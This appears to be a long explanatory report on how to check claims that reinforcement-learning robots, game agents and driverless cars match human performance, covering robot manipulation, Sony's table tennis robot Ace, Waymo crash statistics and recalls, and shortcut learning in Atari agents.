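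The team also tried new conditions, forcing grippers open in the middle of a task and moving the circuit board during insertion. The robot recovered in these demonstrations, but the team did not measure a success rate. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that HIL-SERL and the methods that followed it do not explicitly deal with visual robustness, so a developer can't assume that a policy will still work if the lighting changes.

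### Improving a general-purpose robot model through practice

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. A *vision-language-action model* is more general. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and outputs movements. Developers usually train these models to imitate recordings from many robots. In *π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops such models, added reinforcement learning with a method called RECAP.

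In RECAP, the robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network then learns a value function from all the attempts. The reward is -1 for every step, with a large additional penalty for failure, so the value during a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

The value function makes it possible to grade individual actions. The *advantage* of an action is how much better things went than expected:

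advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take 100 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the second prediction were 90 more steps, the advantage would be −50 − 90 + 100 = −40.

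RECAP labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, and gives the label to the model as extra text. Human corrections are always labeled positive. The model trains on both kinds of action and is then prompted to produce positive ones. This avoids computing a policy gradient, which is hard for models of this kind.

| Task | Time limit | Result after RECAP |
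|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour after two rounds of practice |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | Under 90% success, but more than twice as many shirts per hour |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Over 90% success, more than twice as many drinks per hour |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | About 90% success at folding and labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
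| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 s | 97% success |

The robots needed only modest practice, with 300 attempts per round for T-shirts and shorts and 960 for boxes, of which 360 included human help. The method can also remove a specific fault. In the collar task, the team started each attempt with the shirt in a position that often led the earlier model to fold it wrongly. Two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections brought success to 97%.

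Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with earlier versions of their model and with two other training methods, so the results measure progress in robotics but not how far the robot is from matching a human barista or packer. They describe matching people's robustness, speed and fluency as a major challenge. Most failures in the box task happened because the robot ran out of time, which is much less serious than breaking something.

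They also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours in a home that was new to it. The home test is better evidence of how the robot handles new conditions. A checker would need the number of attempts, failures and interventions to calculate a failure rate for either run.

RECAP still needs people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It also explores little, finding new solutions mainly through random variation in the model's behaviour and human corrections. *ExToken* (2026) addresses this problem with more structured exploration. Other methods use human corrections more directly in training vision-language-action models. According to *Semantics-to-Contact*, ConRFT combines imitation with Q-learning so that less practice is needed, and HAPO uses interventions to steer a model away from poor movements.

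### Ace, the table tennis robot

Sport has fixed rules and a human opponent who is trying to win, which most manipulation research lacks. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes Ace, a robot arm with eight joints that Sony AI built to play table tennis under official competition rules. Ace's matches are the best direct comparison so far between a learned robot controller and skilled people.

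#### How Ace sees and moves

Ace uses nine ordinary cameras and three systems built around *event-based* sensors, which register only changes in brightness, so they can follow very fast motion. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Ace measures the ball's position 200 times a second with millimetre accuracy and its spin up to 700 times a second.

The robot's delay from seeing to moving is 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. Sensing takes about half of that time, and calculation and the motors take the rest. A ball at 15 metres a second travels 30 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. In 230 milliseconds it travels almost 3.5 metres, which is longer than the table, so a person has to start the stroke based on a prediction of where the ball will go.

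During a rally, the policy makes a decision every 32 milliseconds from recent measurements of the ball and the planned state of the arm. Another program turns the decision into a smooth movement. Before the arm moves, the software plans how to stop it and checks both the movement and the stop for collisions. A video that AIhub published with *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) shows Ace changing its stroke in a split second after the ball hits the net.

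#### How Ace learned

Ace learned its rally strokes entirely in simulation, using a model-free actor-critic method. About 60% of the simulated shots it faced came from statistical models of real human play, and the rest were synthetic. During training, the critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the policy received only noisy, delayed measurements like those in a real match. The policy doesn't need the critic during a match, so it could benefit from this extra information in training without depending on it later. The policy then ran on the real robot without further training.

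Not everything Ace does comes from reinforcement learning. A search program and a conventional motion planner produced its serves in the *Nature* matches, and those serves won 16 points outright against the elite players. For those matches the team also prepared several rally policies with different rewards, and sometimes used a separate program to choose between them.

#### The matches of April 2025

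Ace played five elite players, who each had more than ten years of experience and trained about 20 hours a week, and two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Ace won three of the five matches against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals but won one game in those matches.

The result looks closer when counted by games, because Ace won only 6 of its 13 against the elite players. It won three matches by two games to one and lost the other two without winning a game. Five matches are also very few, and three wins would be unsurprising for a robot that wins anywhere from 25% to 90% of such matches. Duerr and colleagues use the wording "competitive with elite players" in their abstract, which fits this evidence better than "better than elite players".

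Ace won through quick reactions, consistent returns and varied spin, not by hitting harder. Its fastest return in these matches left the racket at about 16 metres a second, compared with about 26 for the fastest human return.

#### What the cameras and the table contribute

To test how much sensing mattered, the team recorded 139 serves and 484 other strokes by human players and replayed the measurements to different versions of the policy in a partly simulated test. Performance fell steadily as the measurements became less frequent. A policy trained without spin measurements did clearly worse but still returned more than 65% of the shots, probably because it could infer some of the spin from the ball's path.

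The fixed setup also makes the problem easier. The table's size and position never change, the cameras stay in place, and the policy has to follow only one ball of known weight and size. The simulator therefore needs good models of only a few things, mainly the ball's flight and its bounce on the table and racket. A kitchen robot, by contrast, has to find objects it has never seen, often with its own arm blocking the view. Ace shows that a learned policy can match skilled people at very fast movement when it has excellent measurements, but not how well such a policy would do without them.

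Even this simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so real balls flew further than predicted, according to lead engineer Peter Dürr. The team noticed only when stronger opponents hit harder smashes.

#### The 2026 matches against professionals

In December 2025 Ace won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports matches against eight more professionals between February and April 2026. All eight had a current or recent world ranking and were playing Ace for the first time.

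| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi, two sessions | 32 (women) | 75% and 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

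Sony AI counts this as beating seven of the eight, because Ace won at least one match against each of them. It won most of its matches against five. Its record is much better against the women than against the men, and it never beat Ono, whose best ranking is the lowest in the table. Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals in team events, guessed that Ace could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th place among men. She thought men with stronger serves and more power could break through its defence.

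These results come from the developer's own website, and five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without external umpires. They are still strong evidence, since Ace beat Hirano and Kihara under official rules with umpires present. But the opponents had no earlier match in which to look for weaknesses, while Ace had trained on shots from earlier matches, including some against professionals. A series of rematches would show whether players can learn to beat it.

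The 2026 robot used a different controller from the one in the *Nature* paper. A single, larger network replaced the set of rally policies and could combine three directions with three kinds of spin. A new reward encouraged the robot to move early to where it would hit the ball. Sony AI also improved the physics models and the method for finding serves, fitted stronger motors, removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot's base and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Nobody can therefore say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

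### From a demonstration to a shift

A table tennis player can lose many points and still win the match. In a factory, most failures stop the line or produce a faulty part, so succeeding more often than it fails would not make a robot useful there.

Take a robot that has succeeded in 100 test attempts out of 100. By the rule of three, it could still fail about 3% of the time. If it completes one cycle a minute, an eight-hour shift has 480 cycles, and

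480 × 0.03 ≈ 14 failures.

The true number of failures per shift may be zero, but a manager who has only the test result can't rule out as many as 14, or almost two an hour. Faster work raises the possible number of failures because the robot makes more attempts. At 4.8 seconds per memory card, HIL-SERL could attempt 6,000 insertions in a shift, and a 3% failure rate would mean 180 failures.

| Failure rate per cycle | Expected failures in 480 cycles | Chance of a shift without failures | Failure-free test attempts needed to support it |
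|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | Practically zero | 30 |
| 3% | 14 | Less than one in a million | 100 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.8% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 62% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% | 30,000 |

If workers at the same station make one mistake in 1,000 cycles, a developer needs about 3,000 test attempts without a failure to show that the robot is at least as reliable. Those attempts take more than six full shifts. Someone also has to count the workers' mistakes, which is easy to forget.

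RECAP succeeds roughly 90% of the time on several tasks. At the slower pace of 200 seconds per espresso, a robot makes 144 attempts in a shift, and a 10% failure rate again means about 14 failures. A café might accept that if the robot detects the problem and tries again, but an undetected failure in a factory sends a faulty part to the next station. Developers should therefore report how many failures the robot detected, how many it corrected and how many needed a person. If someone needs two minutes to fix each of the 14 failures, one robot takes up about half an hour of that person's shift.

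Failures also tend to come in groups, for example when sunlight moves across the bench, a gripper pad wears down, or a new batch of parts is slightly different. A hundred attempts in one afternoon can miss all of these changes, so a test should cover whole shifts and several batches of parts.

### Tests beyond the developers' own laboratories

Luo, Amin, Duerr and their colleagues all tested systems they had built themselves. Shared tasks make such results easier to compare. The timing belt task in the HIL-SERL experiments, for example, comes from a standard set of assembly tasks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so other laboratories can try it. *ReF-HIL* runs the public HIL-SERL code on a different robot arm with five new tasks. This is a useful check, although researchers presenting a rival method have little reason to get the best performance from the older one.

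The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulator, where robots had to move between rooms and use both arms. The winning entry, which learned by imitation, earned about 26% of the available score. Because the score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, the winner completed at most about 26% of the tasks. People had already completed the same tasks by steering the simulated robot to record training data for the organisers. The winning result was far from human reliability, though newer systems may have improved on it.

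## Checking a claim of human-level driving

A claim that a computer drives as well as a person can rest on two kinds of evidence. The first is research showing that a policy trained by reinforcement learning does well in a simulator or in races. That success clearly comes from reinforcement learning, but the policy avoids most of the difficulties of real traffic. The second is a company's data showing that its driverless cars crash less often than people do on the same streets. Those cars do face real traffic, but their software combines many methods, so the data can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Success in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

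### Races against champions

Reinforcement learning first beat expert drivers in races. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues at Sony AI, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, which drives in a PlayStation game that simulates the physics of racing cars. Sophy lost a team competition against four of the world's best players in July 2021 and won the rematch in October.

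*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a real drone that flew through a course of gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. It learned in simulation, and the team used recordings from real flights to correct the simulator. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots.

Both systems worked on a closed course with one clear aim and no pedestrians. Some failures that are acceptable in a race would also be unacceptable in traffic. Swift won most of its races even though it crashed in about a third of them. In eight of its ten losses, it had hit its opponent or a gate.

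### Self-play in GIGAFLOW

Other road users are hard to simulate. Recorded cars, for example, don't react to what the driving policy does. In *self-play*, copies of the policy act as the other traffic, so the traffic reacts and improves along with the learner. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple through self-play in their simulator, GIGAFLOW, without any recordings of human driving.

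GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Every world uses one of eight maps, which together have 136 km of road. GIGAFLOW stretches, flips and distorts the maps at random. It also puts the road users in random places and gives each one a destination, often with points to visit on the way.

A single network with six million parameters controls every road user, including the lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. They behave differently because each one receives an extra input that describes its vehicle and the weights in its reward. The reward is positive for reaching goals and negative for collisions, red-light violations, poor lane-keeping and harsh acceleration. The program draws the weights at random, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. When the network controls one road user, it doesn't receive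 the others' weights, so it has to learn to handle all of these driving styles. After training, a developer can select a cautious style just by changing the extra input.

The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with points along the lanes and road edges, rather than camera images. This input has some noise and some objects missing. A full car would need a separate perception system to produce it.

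The developers update the network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one step. Most simulated driving is uneventful. On an empty straight road, for example, the value function predicts the return almost exactly, so each action's advantage is close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing. GIGAFLOW therefore discards up to 80% of the experience and keeps the moments that turned out much better or worse than expected.

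A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It costs under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training. CARLA sends the car along routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds based on recorded drives. The policy beat the best earlier result on each benchmark, even though each of those results came from a system built specifically for that benchmark.

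| Benchmark | Scenes | Collisions | Causes, according to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 | 9 from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, 4 from pedestrians who did not react, 2 from other road users who broke traffic-light rules |
| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 | 104 from unavoidable behaviour of simulated drivers, 78 from scenes that began with a collision, 5 avoidable and the policy's fault |

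The developers judged the causes themselves, but they published videos of all the collisions, so others can check.

### What the simulator results leave open

These scores compare the policy with other programs, not with people. Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 add up to less than 4,410 km, with five collisions that the developers blame on the policy. On city streets in the United States, human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 396,000 km. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the scenes contain many merges and difficult turns and the benchmark counts collisions too slight for a police report. But even with no collisions, 4,410 km would be far too short to show human-level safety.

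In the paper, the policy drives an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. That figure comes from GIGAFLOW's own simulator, where the other drivers are copies of the policy. People may do things that no copy would do, so the figure can't be compared with a human crash rate.

The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another car. nuPlan has no penalty for running a red light and strongly rewards progress, so a policy can gain points there by running one. Any report of a benchmark score should therefore list the violations that the benchmark penalizes.

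*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt by other researchers to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with a public simulator, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Their policies did not perform as well as GIGAFLOW's. This leaves the original claim without independent confirmation but doesn't refute it, because the researchers had changed the training process.

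A policy trained only with copies of itself may also drive in ways that people find hard to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. To address it, the method adds a reward for actions that are likely under a model trained to imitate human driving.

A little human data can help when the simulator has few maps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of test scenes with simulated traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%. Training on 50,000 maps with no human data helped more, lowering the rate to 3.8%, which is still high for scenes that represent ordinary traffic.

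*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replaces the list of positions with camera images. Direct reinforcement learning from images took too much computing, so the researchers used DAgger, an imitation method in which a teacher supplies the correct action for situations that arise when the student acts. They report that the resulting policy also works with real-world images after its perception is adjusted. They tested it on benchmarks, not in a car in traffic.

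### Reinforcement learning in Waymo's cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. Its researchers combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2023). They trained a policy to maximise

expected return + λ × log-probability of the human driver's action

The number λ sets how strongly the policy should copy people. The reward penalises collisions and leaving the road, which guides the policy in near-collisions, where it has few human examples to copy. After training on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, the policy trained with both imitation and this reward had 38% fewer failures than pure imitation in the most difficult simulated scenes, though imitation already did well in easy ones.

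That paper describes an experiment, not the software in Waymo's taxis. In a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, Waymo presented reinforcement learning in simulation as one part of a training process that also uses recorded driving. The taxis also rely on several kinds of sensor and on detailed maps, and Waymo says a car can request information from a human agent in unusual situations. The company's crash data reflect the performance of this whole system, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning in simulation contributes.

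### Waymo's crash data to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

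| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
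| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police reports and mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports a reduction of 94.8%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. A count of 3 is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be as small as 85% or as large as 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time. A few missing reports could change the result noticeably but not reverse it.

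The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even slight contacts to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which raised its reporting threshold in June 2025. People usually call the police only after something worse. To make the two kinds of report comparable, the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported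 each incident to the police, keeping the doubtful cases in the comparison.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
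| All | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The uncertainty in the total comes almost entirely from Waymo's 64 crashes, because the human rate rests on about 900,000. For a count of independent events, the standard error is roughly the square root of the count, here 8. The 95% interval is

64 ± 1.96 × 8 ≈ 48 to 80 crashes

or 0.97 to 1.60 per million miles. Dividing by the human rate of 4.06 gives 0.24 to 0.39, so Waymo's crash rate was between 61% and 76% lower. Teoh and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 0.25 to 0.40.

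That interval covers chance but not mistakes in judging which incidents to count. Waymo reported 372 incidents in driverless operation. Teoh and colleagues considered 25 of them clearly reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and excluded the other 308. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce 203 crashes, so Waymo would be no better than people only if at least 139 of the excluded incidents belonged in the count. Errors on that scale are unlikely, particularly since the police had been involved in only 16% of the incidents judged not reportable. Counting only the 25 clear cases would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one.

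No one died in these crashes, but the study can't show that Waymo prevents deaths. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 in 50 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have about a one in three chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash. Waymo itself says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

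The IIHS study is only partly independent of Waymo's analysis. Both use the crash reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA and the mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily.

### How fair the comparison is

Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so a comparison that ignored them would make people look safer than they are. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human crash rate, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, though local rates may differ. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

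The choice of area matters more, at least in San Francisco. With the same allowance for unreported crashes, the human injury crash rates from Teoh and colleagues come to about 1.96 in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco, the rate comes to 1.87, while Waymo uses 6.71. The IIHS figure covers a wide region that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is reasonable because people crash more in dense traffic, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of the human crashes in its overall benchmark. Using 1.87 there instead of 6.71 would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%.

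Waymo's cars also drove on slower streets. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 48% happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways for both groups, but they had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not correct for the remaining difference. Its effect on the total number of crashes is hard to predict, since slow streets have more intersections and parked cars. But crashes there tend to be milder, so Waymo's injury record probably looks somewhat better than it would on faster roads.

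About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. But airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is the right reference for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes. Asking whether Waymo drives as well as a careful, sober person requires the crash rate of such drivers, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they crashed at half the average rate, or 2.03 times per million miles, Waymo's rate of 1.28 in the IIHS study would still be 37% lower. Careful drivers would match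 Waymo only if their rate were less than a third of the average.

People also drive older cars on average. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so the age of the vehicles makes little difference.

Austin is the exception in the table in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, with a Waymo crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there in about half a million miles, so its true rate could be anything from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. That range is too wide to show whether Waymo was better or worse than people in Austin. By June 2026 the cars had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark.

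Both analyses pool data from years of driving across many versions of the software. They support the claim that Waymo's cars have crashed less than average drivers on city streets in these areas. They are weaker evidence about the newest software and include no comparison for freeways.

### Other operators

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies published no mileage or very little.

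| Company | Incidents reported to NHTSA, 2021–2024 | Possibly reportable to police | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89, of which 64 driverless | 1.28 in driverless operation |
| Cruise | 141 | 50, of which 41 driverless | Unknown |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | Unknown |

Cruise's lower crash count doesn't mean that it was safer, since it may have driven far fewer miles. The company withdrew its driverless cars in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash, which shows how much these comparisons depend on honest reporting.

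According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim to be safer than human drivers. Outsiders can't check such a claim without knowing how many miles the cars have driven. A crash count alone can also make a company look worse than it is. The newspaper found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per mile across the federal data was falling.

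### School buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. The Austin school district counted 19 violations in the first months of the 2025–26 school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, the car drove on while a student who had just passed in front of it was still crossing the road.

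The cause was a conflict between two aims of Waymo's software, which was designed to stop for school buses but also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. Waymo says that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the bus, and that it knew of no collisions.

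Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The recall was mainly a formal notice of a safety defect, since Waymo owns the cars and can fix them with a software update. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the update had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers in this important area". To check that claim, we would need to know how many school buses the cars met, how many they passed illegally, and the same two figures for human drivers.

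In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the repair complete. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and records it. If observers watched the cars meet 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, the rule of three would put the violation rate below 1 in 1,000.

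### Freeways and the operational design domain

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, in which its developer intends it to drive. Waymo widened its vehicles' domain in November 2025, when it began offering driverless freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". A Waymo engineer added that crashes are more severe on freeways than on city streets, and that construction and police activity can look different there.

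The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane. Waymo paused freeway rides that month and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles, by NHTSA's count. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to cars failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

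In the second of these causes, as in the school-bus fault, a sensible aim overrode a more important one. A badly weighted reward could produce such behaviour, but so could hand-written rules. Waymo's descriptions of the defects leave both possibilities open, so the failures can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, and neither can the low crash rate.

Waymo resumed freeway service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.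 The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to construction workers. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other areas too. It said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second followed a collision. A car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for intersections by 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

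Sometimes the quickest remedy is to shrink the operational design domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down but didn't stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its cars still entered flooded streets despite the new limits, so in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas.

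Several of these failures came in groups. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day because they ran the same software and met the same kind of closure, and any other car in the fleet might have done the same. The interval for the IIHS count assumes that crashes are independent, so it would be too narrow if crashes came in groups like this. A developer would learn almost nothing about construction zones from a million more miles on open freeways, so it has to count how many different closures the cars have met and how many they handled correctly.

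## Finding failures that occur without an attacker

A policy can match a person's score without doing the task the way a person does it. Training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, and under one fixed set of conditions several different behaviours may earn the same amount, so ordinary test scores don't show which one the policy learned. The difference appears only when conditions change or someone measures an outcome that the reward left out.

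Researchers distinguish three mechanisms behind these failures. In *shortcut learning*, the policy relies on a cue that happened to accompany success in training. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the policy stays skilful in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In *reward misspecification*, the policy does what the reward encourages, but the reward doesn't match what the developers wanted. More varied training can help with the first two, which often overlap, but it can't fix a misspecified reward.

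### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Atari Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that high-scoring policies had learned to use the height of the opponent's paddle in this way.

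The team first looked at importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a policy's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is roughly what a person would look at. The team then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play, and the policy could no longer even catch the ball. An importance map shows which parts of an image matter to a policy, but not how the policy uses them, so the maps did not reveal this fault.

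To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues built agents whose decisions people can read. Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and picks an action with a decision tree. A person can delete any relation that should not matter. When the researchers removed the opponent's position from the distances, the agent had to rely on the ball, which corrected the fault. However, someone first had to notice the misleading cue. The researchers also gave the agent the list of objects, which is far easier to produce for Pong than for a street.

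### Simplified games that people find easier

A policy that fails on a harder version of a game may fail only because of the added difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on versions that should be easier or no harder. The paper's software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game is running. It can stop traffic, remove enemies or change colours, and it offers more than 224 variations of 33 games.

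They tested six kinds of agent that had learned only the original games. For comparison, they recruited people online and analysed the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. The study covered 15 games with one change each. The table shows typical scores before and after the change for DQN, for IMPALA (an actor-critic agent with a more complex network) and for people.

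| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
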